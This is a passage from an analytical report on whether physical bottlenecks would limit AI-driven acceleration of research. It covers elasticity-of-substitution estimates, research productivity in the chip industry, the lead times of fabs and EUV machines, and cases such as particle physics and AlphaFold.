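Every estimate of σ therefore needs an extra assumption. Oberfield and Raval avoid some of the difficulty by comparing places in the same year. Young assumes that shocks to the productivity of different inputs are unrelated. He calls this assumption "heroic", but he tests how much his other results depend on it. The same problem arises in estimating σ for research, since instruments and scientific methods have changed at least as much as factories have.

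A single σ for all capital averages over different kinds, such as computers and buildings. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* separated these kinds in a panel of European countries. It found that computing, communications equipment and intellectual property together were substitutes for labour, while traditional capital was a complement to it. AI belongs with the computers and most laboratory equipment with traditional capital, so σ between thinking and experiments may well be lower than the average.

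**More workers or better ones.** Most of the factory data come from changes in the number of workers per machine. Forethought objects that AI researchers will also become smarter and think faster, which should run into bottlenecks later than adding people of the same ability. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster their field would move if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. The median answer was six times. With equal weights and a σ of 0.7, even unlimited thinking could make progress only five times as fast, so either the bottleneck is weaker in AI research than in manufacturing or better researchers get more out of each experiment.

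Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the study of scientific teams suggests the opposite. The inputs in that study did differ in quality, yet one person's brilliance did little to make up for a colleague's weakness. Forethought's point is more convincing when everyone improves at once and the question is how much they can learn from a fixed number of experiments, but none of the studies in the table measured that.

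In Young's data, the ratio of capital to labour changes by a factor of only 1.8 over 34 years. At that pace, a thousandfold change would take about 400 years, so extrapolating to a change that large could be badly wrong in either direction.

### The short run and the long run

Substitution is usually easier when people have time to adapt. If a building firm hires twenty new workers tomorrow, they will have to share the existing diggers. Given a few years, the firm can adopt methods that suit its new mix of workers and machines.

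Charles Jones offered an explanation along these lines in 2003, which Forethought applies to AI. At any one time, the known ways of producing something allow little substitution between inputs, so σ is well below 1. Over time, people invent production processes that make better use of whatever has become plentiful. The long run then looks like the Cobb-Douglas case, with a ρ of zero and no ceiling, even though each method has a severe bottleneck. Laboratories with abundant thinking would at first just have longer queues for their instruments. Later they might simulate more, choose their experiments more carefully and extract more data from each one.

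Some evidence from factories suggests that adaptation weakens a bottleneck but may not remove it. Oberfield and Raval followed the same plants over time and found a σ of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. They also concluded that if higher wages encourage inventors to develop labour-saving technology, the long-run elasticity lies between their main estimate and 1.

The Cobb-Douglas case also predicts that each input's share of income stays constant, but in recent decades these shares have changed within industries. Labour's share in US manufacturing fell from about 73% in 1970 to 55% in 2011. Young found statistically significant trends in labour's share in 50 of his 61 industries, though he warns that random drift can also produce significant results in such tests.

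Even if Jones's explanation is right, industries have only had to adapt in this way to slow changes. Nobody has observed an industry adapt to a thousandfold increase in one input, let alone within a few years. Forethought replies that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks instead of decades. That is plausible where reorganising means rewriting software. In a chemistry laboratory, a new way of working often requires new instruments, which someone has to build and test, so physical inputs also limit how fast the laboratory can adapt. A field's ρ could therefore be well below zero in the first years of cheap thinking and close to zero a few decades later.

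### What would measure the constant properly

A proper measurement would vary the amounts of thinking and experimentation separately, over a wide range, and for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. In principle, a funder could do this by lottery, giving some laboratories far more AI labour, some more instruments, some both, and a control group neither.

Benjamin Jones proposes a cheaper version that uses AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Researchers would first choose a complete research result as the goal and list the tasks it requires. They would measure how well people and AI perform each task, then vary the inputs to individual tasks and observe the effect on the final result. PaperBench (2025) provides some of the groundwork. It asks AI to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks.

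Ordinary benchmark scores can't reveal a bottleneck because they are the percentage of questions answered correctly. This is an arithmetic average (ρ = 1), so a very good result on one task fully compensates for failure on another. Averaging is a reasonable way to mark an exam but a poor way to predict whether a rocket will fly, since a single failed part can stop it from flying.

A test of whether bottlenecks limit the gains from cheap thinking would vary the amount of AI labour and the number of experiments allowed. AI research is the easiest place to start because its experiments run on computers. Whitfill and Wu, and Besiroglu and co-authors, have already made estimates for this field from past data. Varying AI labour over a wide range matters more than running many trials, because doubling it has nearly the same effect whatever ρ is. With equal weights on the two inputs, a hundredfold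 increase in AI labour makes research 2 times as fast at ρ = −1, 6 times at ρ = −0.2 and 10 times at ρ = 0. To capture long-run substitution, the participants would also need enough time and freedom to redesign their methods around the scarce experiments.

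## What does the history of chip research show?

Computer chips provide the longest good record of both research effort and technological progress. Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies treat each doubling as a target for their research. Because progress was steady for so long, a change in the amount of research behind it should be easy to see.

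### An 18-fold rise in research effort

A doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. Bloom and colleagues treated that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 and compared it with the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they counted only part of the spending, in proportion to the share of each company's patents that concerned semiconductors. They then divided each year's total by graduate pay to get what they call the effective number of researchers, as they did for the whole economy.

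The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold while chips kept improving at the same rate, so growth per effective researcher fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

Research productivity in chips fell so far because density doubled more than 20 times, not because chips are an unusually difficult field. In the formula Bloom and colleagues use, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of technology. They estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in technology. For chips that is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2, so each doubling of density cuts a researcher's contribution to growth by only about 13%. For the US economy as a whole they estimate β at 3.4, so a doubling of technology would cut that contribution by about 90%.

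### Equipment counted as people

The effective number of researchers can be well above the real number because it includes spending on equipment. Matt Clancy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years, but if half the money goes to equipment and materials, it employs only 500 people.

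Bloom and colleagues considered whether this spoils their result. Their check is theoretical. They take a model in which research uses up goods, such as instruments, and ask what would happen if ideas were not getting harder to find:

1. Wages rise in step with technology.
2. A research budget worth 1,000 salaries therefore buys more instruments every year.
3. In the model, the extra instruments are just enough to keep technology growing at a constant rate.

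A constant number of effective researchers should therefore produce steady growth, even if laboratories spend heavily on equipment. In chips, steady growth required 18 times as many effective researchers, so the finding still holds.

However, the check doesn't show what chip research was short of. The basic model has only one kind of good, so instruments can never become more expensive relative to everything else. If the machines needed for each new generation of chips rose in price faster than salaries, companies would have to spend more to do the same experiments. The method would count the extra spending as extra researchers, so a shortage of equipment would look the same as ideas getting harder to find.

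### How solid is the figure of 18?

The figure depends heavily on which companies one counts.

| What is counted | Period | Rise in effective researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, January 2017 draft | 1971–2014 | 78-fold |
| Same draft, without equipment makers | 1971–2014 | 25-fold |
| Bloom and colleagues, later baseline | 1971–2014 | 18-fold |
| Later version, all firms weighted by semiconductor patents | 1971–2014 | 8-fold |
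| Later version, broad count with less weight on conglomerates | 1971–2014 | 26-fold |
| Later version, Intel only | 1971–2014 | 347-fold |
| Nintil, TSMC and equipment suppliers | 1995–2015 | 8-fold |

The research series in the January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues left out AT&T, IBM and other large companies that had long done semiconductor research. Including such firms raised the estimate for 1971, the starting point. Intel's share of that year's total fell from 2.7% to 0.4%, and the estimated rise in research since then shrank from 78-fold to 18-fold.

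The choice of wage matters less. In Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, research productivity falls 5.8% a year instead of 6.8% if graduate wages are assumed to grow one percentage point a year faster. At 5.8% a year, it falls roughly 12-fold over the whole period.

The science blog Nintil suggested that the result might reflect Intel becoming worse at research, since Intel spends far more than any other company in the data. Its rival AMD increased research spending much less, yet by one benchmark AMD's processors became six times faster after 2016, while Intel's became only 1.5 times faster. Nintil's test of this idea excluded both companies and counted only TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes chips designed by others, and the suppliers of manufacturing equipment. Their effective research effort still rose 8-fold in 20 years, a faster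 rate than 18-fold in 43 years.

The most determined attack came from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They argue that four adjustments could erase the rise:

- Counting only semiconductor research reduces it from 18-fold to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues had already found.
- If half of that research now goes into other products, such as solar cells and sensors, 4-fold remains.
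- If the best engineers have left for software, and the average chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas as before, the rise disappears.
- If ageing, bureaucratic companies make ideas twice as hard to put into production, ideas themselves have become easier to find.

Only the first adjustment comes from data. The others use invented, if not absurd, numbers, and Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that true effort stayed constant. But their point about talent exposes a weakness. Bloom and colleagues assume that less able researchers earn less, so spending automatically adjusts for ability. Yet Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned only about 1.2 times the average graduate's income when he worked at Hewlett-Packard in 1976.

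In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone believes that as many researchers of the same quality were working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. That seems a fair challenge. Research effort clearly grew, but the increase could easily be half or twice the usual figure.

Another objection is to the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that after some 25 doublings a chip holds about 32 million times as many transistors, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. Guzey and colleagues calculate that research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors rather than a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues reply that ideas have no natural unit, and that they chose percentages because living standards grow in percentages. The next doubling takes the same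 amount of effort under either measure.

A more recent criticism concerns research in general. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that increased its research spending by 10% got about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the 2010s. The researchers conclude that something other than ideas becoming harder to find has been holding back growth. But patents are only one kind of idea, and Bloom and colleagues measured chip technology directly instead of inferring it from economic growth.

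### Is transistor density the right measure?

Users care about computing power rather than the number of transistors, so *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, compares research spending with processor speed. Speed grew by 52% a year from 1984 to 2003, 23% a year from 2003 to 2011 and 9% a year from 2011 to 2014. Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chips could run faster without overheating. When that stopped, transistor density kept growing but speed grew more slowly.

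The decline in research productivity is steeper by this measure. Soft Machines estimates that the inflation-adjusted spending needed to double processing power rose by 18% a year, doubling about every four years. Total research spending levelled off around 2000, shortly before speed began to falter, and started rising again in 2010. The heat problem explains the slowdown at least as well as the levelling-off in spending does.

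Henry Kressel, of the investment firm Warburg Pincus, agrees that density is a poor measure but draws a more optimistic conclusion. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, he reports that the industry expects the next doubling of density to take ten years instead of two. That would be growth of 7% a year, a fifth of the historical rate, so research productivity would fall another fivefold even if effort stopped growing. But Kressel argues that engineers are now improving chips in other ways, such as stacking components in layers and placing memory closer to the processor.

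Prices have followed a similar pattern. A single transistor sold for $1 in 1960, while Kressel puts the price of a chip with a billion transistors at under $3. At the most advanced plants, however, the cost of making each transistor has begun to rise, so only products that need the highest performance and sell in large numbers justify the expense.

The data on research effort and processor speed end in 2014, before the surge in spending on AI chips. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, still cites the 18-fold figure as evidence of falling research productivity.

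### Why steady progress does not identify the bottleneck

The history of chip research has at least two possible explanations. Ideas for better chips may have become harder to find, so that each step required more of every input. Or researchers may have had plenty of ideas but too few machines to try them on, so that much of the extra thinking was wasted. *Below the Surface* adds the limits set by physics, and argues that in Moore's law these are hard to separate from rising costs. For instance, transistors switch less reliably as they approach the size of atoms, which is a problem even for a team with plenty of staff and equipment.

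To distinguish a shortage of thinking from a shortage of equipment, we need a period when one input grew much faster than the other. If people and equipment both increased 18-fold, research effort in the production formula would also rise 18-fold whatever the value of ρ, because any average of 18 and 18 is 18, so we couldn't use that period to estimate how strong the bottleneck is.

Now suppose that people increased 36-fold and equipment only 9-fold, with equal weights. Research effort rises 18-fold if ρ is 0 and 14.4-fold if ρ is −1. Although there are now four times as many people per machine, predicted progress is only a fifth lower in the second case. That difference is too small to detect in a series that rises 8-fold or 26-fold depending on which firms are included.

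Shares of spending would be more informative, as with future AI budgets. In the same example, the share spent on pay stays at 50% if ρ is 0 but falls to 20% if ρ is −1. Changes in technology could still make the shares harder to interpret, but a shift that large would be hard to miss.

### Pay, equipment and plants

Bloom and colleagues built their series from each company's total research spending, so it can't show such a shift directly. But in their January 2017 draft, research effort rose 25-fold without the equipment makers and 78-fold with them, so research must have grown much faster at the equipment makers than at the chip companies. This hints at a shift, because we would expect it if the industry most needed better machines. However, designing a machine also takes thinking, and the draft's figures for the early years were incomplete.

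Growiec and colleagues report that, for US research as a whole, research capital grew by 3.4% a year from 1968 to 2019 and the number of researchers by 2.1%, so capital per researcher nearly doubled. However, their measure of capital is accumulated research investment, which includes more than equipment. Spending divided by wages grew by about 2.45% a year, slightly faster than the number of researchers, which implies that the share of spending that went to pay fell by roughly a sixth over the period. If chip companies followed the same pattern, most of the 18-fold rise was a real increase in the number of researchers. But they may well not have, because their research depends on unusually expensive machinery.

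Chipmaking machinery has become expensive. Kressel puts the cost of a new state-of-the-art plant at more than $10 billion. According to Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb rather than a measured series, the cost of a plant doubles about every four years. Most of that money pays for making chips to sell, not for research, so the full cost doesn't belong in the research budget.

Chip plants matter to research because a new idea has to work on a production line. According to *Innovating at Speed and at Scale* (2022), a paper on research facilities for semiconductors, developers must show that an innovation fits the most advanced commercial devices before it can reach the market, and the cost and time have often become prohibitive. Fewer companies can now afford to try. Four companies developed chips of the 10-nanometre generation, according to Soft Machines, and three remained after GlobalFoundries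 withdrew from the next one.

This is the best evidence in the chip record that physical inputs have become a tighter limit. It is still ambiguous, because the price of a plant includes the engineering that went into its machines. If AI made that engineering cheap, the plant would cost less, though it would still need materials, construction and time.

### What design software did

Computer-aided design is a more direct test, because it let engineers do one kind of thinking with far less effort. Engineers drew the first microprocessors largely by hand. Now they describe what a chip should do in a kind of programming language, and software arranges the transistors and simulates the circuit before anyone manufactures it.

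The figures that Guzey and colleagues use in their argument about units also give a rough idea of the gain. The number of transistors on a chip was growing about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many effective researchers, so each researcher accounted for some 64,000 times as many new transistors a year. Not all of this increase came from software, since better manufacturing made the transistors small enough to fit and much of a chip consists of copies of the same block. But people could not have arranged and checked billions of transistors by hand.

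Despite this enormous gain, chip density kept growing at 35% a year. People who expect strong bottlenecks can reasonably cite this as a case where one task became almost free and the field did not speed up.

But as with Benjamin Jones's matrix calculations, weak bottlenecks might have produced much the same record. Suppose that arranging and checking transistors accounted for 10% of research spending, and that this work became 64,000 times cheaper. With a fixed budget, progress would be 3 times as fast as without the software if ρ is 0, and 1.23 times as fast if ρ is −1. Over 43 years, the difference between these two cases is about 2 percentage points a year. That could easily go unnoticed, because estimates of the decline in research productivity already range from 4.8% to 7.6% a year, depending on how broadly chip companies are counted. The two cases would be easier to tell apart if design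 had been a larger part of the cost, but the 10% is only an assumption.

The design work itself also grew. *Innovating at Speed and at Scale* attributes the rising cost and delay of new chips partly to their complexity. A chip with a million times as many transistors needs far more arranging and checking, so even a 64,000-fold gain per person may not have lowered the cost of designing a whole chip. The software may have kept Moore's law from ending when chips became too complicated to draw, without visibly speeding it up. To speed up chip research rather than just keep it going, AI would have to lower the cost of design and analysis faster than each new generation of chips adds to the work.

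## What would still limit chip-making if engineering work were free?

If AI made all engineering work in the chip industry free, companies would still have to wait for silicon to pass through their machines and for builders to finish new plants. Once a better chip has been designed, the manufacturer needs a process, the sequence of treatments that turns a blank disc of silicon (a wafer) into finished chips. It also has to reduce defects and build and equip a plant. Some of these steps involve months of waiting, and others involve years.

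### Design

Chip design is nearly all thinking. If a new design suits a process that a plant already runs, the plant can often start printing the chip immediately, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). But it can still take months for the wafers to go through every step in the plant and yield the first chips.

AI already does some design work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that arranges the components on a chip, shortened the wiring on the sixth generation of Google's AI chips by 6.2%. Shorter wires speed up communication within the chip but add little computing power. AlphaChip also predates the AI agents of 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to what AI could now do for chip design.

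Design also depends on the manufacturing process. Inference Magazine argues that a large part of the gain between chip generations comes from smaller transistors. Nvidia could not shrink them between its Hopper and Blackwell chips, and got much of Blackwell's extra performance by making the chip bigger. Free design work would help least when the process has stopped improving.

### Test wafers

Process development mixes thinking with physical trials. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes this work at Lam Research, a maker of chip equipment. Nearly half of the hundreds of steps in making a chip use a plasma (an electrically charged gas) to etch holes or deposit layers. For each step, engineers look for a recipe of pressure, power, gas flows and temperature that produces the right shape. Trillions of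 combinations may be possible, but engineers typically test only about a hundred because each trial costs more than $1,000 for the wafer, the machine time and the electron microscope.

Kanarik and colleagues turned this search into a game in which players used a simulator calibrated with real data to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole while spending as little as possible. The best of six professional engineers spent $105,000, and senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress. Three algorithms with no prior knowledge of etching beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. But when that engineer did the early exploration and the best algorithm did the fine-tuning, the median cost fell to $52,000.

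These results give a rough idea of how well thinking can replace test wafers. Experience halved the cost, and dividing the work well between expert and algorithm halved it again. An AI that knows plasma physics might also do the expert's part, which these algorithms could not. But Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to still need new data close to the target, where the settings interact in ways too complex to predict. They studied only one step, and they used a simulator because real wafers and machines vary too much for a fair comparison.

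A complete new process takes years. TSMC said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that its N2 process had entered high-volume production in late 2025 and that the next full step, A14, would follow in 2028. A14 will make chips nearly 20% denser, which is roughly 7% a year, about the slow rate that Kressel reported.

New machines need long trials too. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. Its newest version, High NA, prints finer detail. Customers had run more than 300,000 wafers on High NA machines by October 2025, according to ASML (2025). But the machines weren't used for a high-volume logic product until 2026, when Intel qualified them for some layers of its 18A chips, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic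 product*.

### Raising the yield

Raising the yield, the percentage of chips that work, takes a long time. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when a plant makes a thousand wafers a day, according to a post on the forum LessWrong by an engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung chip plant in the United States. Engineers therefore run wafers, trace the failures, adjust the process and repeat. At the leading edge, this has usually taken one to two years.

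AI can speed up the tracing, but not a wafer's movement through the plant. Suppose each run takes three months and an effort needs six runs, or 18 months in total. If better analysis cuts that to three runs, the wait falls to nine months. In practice, plants overlap their runs, which complicates the calculation, but most of the gain from free engineering would come from needing fewer runs.

### Plants and machines

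C.C. Wei, the chairman of TSMC, told analysts that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, and that there are "no shortcuts". TSMC had by then finished building its second plant in Arizona, but did not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

Some of this time is not physically necessary. VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) argues for reforming the US rules on building chip plants. The underlying data cover 635 plants built between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production, but 584 in Japan and 736 in the US, according to TrendForce. The gap is wider when permits and design are included. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives 19 months for a plant in Taiwan, while Semiconductor Digest gives 38 months for one in the US. Concrete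 hardens at the same rate in both places, so most of the difference must come from regulation, organisation and experience. AI could help with organisation and experience, but even at Taiwan's pace, American builders would still need 19 months.

Exyte estimates that equipment accounts for over 80% of the investment in a chip plant. A large plant may hold 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for power, gases and other supplies. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Samsung engineer reports that customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. Assembly alone takes four or five months, and assembly and installation together take seven to nine.

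ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, four more than the year before, according to its *Financial performance*. In July 2026, ASML (2026) estimated that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines, those without High NA, that year. It planned to add 30% to that capacity for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would mean about 85 machines and then 110. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports sales of 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, which fits the estimate for 2026.

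By October, ASML expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). It had broken ground on a large new site in Eindhoven, but the first phase will not be ready until 2029. ASML has increased production, but even with customers eager to pay, it can't do so suddenly, partly because it relies on 5,100 suppliers (ASML, *2025 Annual Report*) and many of them have to expand as well. ASML is also using engineering to make up for the shortage of machines, by upgrading those that customers already own and selling new ones that process more wafers.

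| Step | Thinking | Waiting for matter | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Circuits, layout, simulation | Printing the first chips | Months for the printing |
| New process | Choosing recipes to test | Test wafers and measurements | Two to three years between TSMC's N2 and A14 |
| Yield | Tracing defects | Repeated production runs | One to two years |
| Plant | Planning and coordination | Construction and installation | Two to three years |
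| EUV machine | Design and scheduling | Making parts, assembly, calibration | 12 to 18 months from order |

### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The engineer asked what would happen to chip production if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, starting tomorrow. The answer was that over the next two to three years, annual growth would rise from 7% to between 8.4% and 9.1% for total chip output, and from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2% for advanced chips. After three years, the industry would be making only about 8% to 11% more advanced chips than without the AI.

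The main limits would be the slow supply of EUV machines and the need to run real wafers. Chip-makers would also still have to wait for some physical processes. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before certain faults appear.

Capable humanoid robots would barely change the estimate. Advanced plants already move and process wafers automatically, using specialised machinery that is more reliable than a general-purpose robot, so people mostly do maintenance and repairs. A robot that fitted the wrong seal in an expensive machine could cause enormous losses, and plants would want months of testing before trusting robots with such work. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%. Technicians are in short supply, but entry-level training takes only eight to ten weeks and a full qualification two years, so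 the engineer thinks money and better teaching can solve the shortage.

The engineer is 70% to 80% confident in this analysis of the bottlenecks and much less confident in the assumptions about AI. The increase of 20% to 30% in the growth rate is "ultimately a guess", and companies keep secret much of the data that would improve it. Several developments would change the engineer's mind:

- simulations that predict yield accurately without physical wafers
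- a rise in ASML's output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years
- concrete that reaches full strength in hours
- a quite different way of printing tiny patterns, using machines that are easier to make
- past cases in which automation removed the need for physical trial and error in a similarly complex industry

The percentages don't come from a model, but the lead times alone make it likely that the effect over two or three years would be small. By TSMC's figures, a plant begun on the day the AI arrived would reach full output three to five years later. Until then, any extra chips would have to come from plants that already exist or are under construction.

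The 14% baseline looks less certain because demand for AI chips has led ASML to plan for 30% more EUV machines a year, even without free engineering. New machines add to a large existing stock, so making 30% more of them would not raise chip output by 30%. Still, investment alone may change the growth rate of advanced chip-making by more than the 3 or 4 percentage points that the engineer attributes to AI.

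### The case for larger gains

Forethought separates two ways AI could increase the supply of computing power and so help create better AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI does all the cognitive research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each factory makes better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips, and do the mining, transport and construction this requires.

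Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, ask whether each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The test is how many times output doubles when the total input so far doubles. Above one, each doubling of output takes less time than the last. Their reasoning for chip technology goes as follows:

1. In the past, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar.
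2. If thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, doubling the thinking alone brings three.
3. Better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, which raises the effective figure to about six.
4. The easiest improvements have gone, so they reduce it to four, and then somewhat further because many experts think current chip technology is near its limits.

The result is still well above one, and they estimate about a 65% chance that this loop would accelerate. The historical return is high because computing power rose much more than research effort, which rose 18-fold.

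The second step is correct only in the Cobb-Douglas case. If ρ is negative, thinking's share of costs falls below 60% as thinking becomes more plentiful. A return of four at a 60% share falls to one at a 15% share. With a fixed supply of test wafers and equipment, the share reaches 15% when thinking is 8.5 times as plentiful as today if ρ is −1, about 210 times if ρ is −0.4, and about 44,000 times if ρ is −0.2. Progress would continue beyond that point, but it would stop accelerating unless the physical inputs grew too.

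Davidson and colleagues put the odds for chip production at about 80%. If robots can build everything that chip-making needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. If the extra chips also run AI that improves the robots, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could reduce these gains, but they point out that innovation has so far more than made up for such shortages. They call the work a rough research note, and their odds leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

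Both loops could also run for a long time. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold with the current approach, and perhaps a millionfold if chips used close to the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. Production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth.

### Where they disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the Samsung engineer estimates how many chips can be made, while the chip-technology loop concerns what each chip can do. If plants print the same number of wafers but every chip is twice as fast, the supply of new computing power doubles. The engineer explicitly leaves better designs and software out of the estimate, and accepts that AI might improve very quickly through software.

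The supply of AI chips can also grow faster than the supply of chips overall. Inference Magazine estimates that the nearly 1.2 million Nvidia chips that five large buyers acquired in 2024 used less than 1% of TSMC's most advanced capacity. AI companies could therefore get more chips by outbidding phone makers for wafers, without anyone building a new plant. This works only while other customers are still using wafers that AI companies could buy instead. In April 2026, TSMC was building three more plants for its N3 process because capacity was so tight.

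The time horizons differ as well. Forethought accepts that bringing new technology into a factory takes months, printing a stock of new chips takes many more, and building plants takes years. In one of its scenarios, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only later, which is compatible with the engineer's figures for the first two or three years. At 14% annual growth, the output of advanced chips doubles in 5.3 years. At the engineer's upper figure of 18.2%, output doubles in 4.1 years.

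Accelerating progress can also start very slowly. Davidson and colleagues give the example of world population, which took 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, while the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. An 80% chance that chip production would accelerate therefore doesn't imply that fast growth is likely in the next few years.

The two sides do disagree about the following decade. The engineer thinks of robots mainly as workers inside a chip plant, where little is left to automate. Forethought imagines them throughout the supply chain, making the parts for lithography machines and the tools that make those parts. Such robots could ease the shortage of EUV machines after a few years, since the shortage comes largely from the time suppliers need to expand. The engineer doubts that ordinary research will produce capable humanoid robots within ten years, and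 Forethought also expects chip production to be the last of the loops that AI automates.

They also differ on how far thinking can replace test wafers. Forethought treats chip technology as purely cognitive work, although it acknowledges that hardware experiments must happen in the physical world. The engineer thinks simulating yield would require an almost perfect model of physics at the nanometre scale.

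Recent research suggests that simulations of chip-making still need to improve. *EPreNet*, a 2026 paper on predicting the shapes that etching produces, notes that most such AI models cover only a few key parameters. An earlier network it cites predicted how far etched patterns would deviate from the design with an average error just below 15%, but chipmakers need accuracy close to the size of atoms. Physical trials also remain necessary in much simpler work. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, an AI-run experiment produced rules for growing thin films of the semiconductor gallium oxide. A person who then followed the rules by hand needed 58 runs to come close to the AI's best result, even though there were only four settings to adjust.

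AI might not have to simulate every atom, though. Inference Magazine gives the example of protein structures, which biologists used to work out by growing crystals and firing X-rays at them. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, learned from past results to predict the structures without growing crystals, whereas in 2014 automating this work would have seemed to require robots to grow them. A similar shortcut for chip processes would remove many rounds of test wafers, speeding up work on both yield and new processes.

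Automating chip-making would also require a great deal of data. AlphaFold learned from a large public archive of protein structures that biologists had already measured. The equivalent data on chip-making belong to a few secretive companies, and engineers pass much of the know-how to each other without writing it down. Inference Magazine therefore expects that only TSMC will be able to automate its own work.

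## How far do experiments hold back other sciences?

AlphaFold made predicting protein structures nearly effortless, as software had done for designing chip layouts and computers had done for the arithmetic in economics and particle physics. In each case, it is hard to tell whether a bottleneck elsewhere limited progress or the automated task was too small a part of the work to matter.

### Three tasks that became almost free

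Matrix calculation, which computers do quickly, is a small part of the work in economics. Benjamin Jones lists the steps of a project that uses US government records. The economist has to think of a question and a way to answer it, get approval from the Census Bureau, gain access to one of its data centres, learn how the databases are organised, write code, check the results and go through a disclosure process. Faster calculation shortens only the time it takes to run the code.

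Jones's comparison with a lifetime of hand calculation also exaggerates the gain, since no economist would have attempted such a calculation. The case is weak evidence about experiments, because the parts of economics that stayed slow were other kinds of thinking and getting permission. An AI that could do all the thinking might shorten most of the tasks listed.

Particle physics is a better test because computing was a substantial expense there from early on. In 1955, according to HSF Training's *History of HEP and ML*, Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley built a $1.25 million detector at a $9 million accelerator and bought a $0.2 million IBM computer to analyse the data. The formulas for the particles' motion were easy to program, but the detector recorded the particles as tracks in photographs, which no program could read. For the first 10 to 20 years, people, mostly women, found the tracks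 by eye. A faster computer would not have eased this bottleneck, because the existing one already stood idle some of the time.

The prices also show roughly how much of the cost is computing: 14% of the total for detector and computer, or 2% with the accelerator included. Suppose computing has since become a billion times cheaper. On a fixed budget, with a 14% share, particle physics would now progress 17 times as fast as it would have without the price drop if ρ is 0, but only 1.35 times as fast if ρ is −1. With a 2% share, the figures are 1.5 and 1.04.

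Nobody measures progress in physics precisely enough to tell a 1.5-fold speed-up from a 1.04-fold one, but a 17-fold speed-up would have been hard to miss. The right share is probably in between, because many experiments used the same particle accelerator. The economist Bronwyn Hall examined this history in a discussion of Jones's paper. According to Jones's summary, computing radically improved key tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important ones. Jones adds that new tools can create new tasks for people. On balance, this is modest evidence for a bottleneck.

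AlphaFold is the most recent case and the hardest to judge. Duraisamy writes in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that working out the structure of one protein used to take an entire PhD, and AlphaFold does it in seconds. Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the system, has compared its output to a billion years of PhD work done in one year. Like the lifetime of matrix arithmetic, that figure counts work nobody would have done, because most of the structures were not worth a PhD each.

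Jones argues that AlphaFold has not by itself done much to speed up drug design. It predicts a protein's static shape, which is only one early step towards a drug. But finding structures may always have been a small share of the cost of drug design. If it made up 2% of that cost and became a million times cheaper, drug design would be 1.32 times as fast with ρ at 0 and 1.04 times as fast with ρ at −1. It is also too early to look for the effect in new medicines, since the version of AlphaFold that won the prize dates from 2021 and a drug usually takes longer than that to develop.

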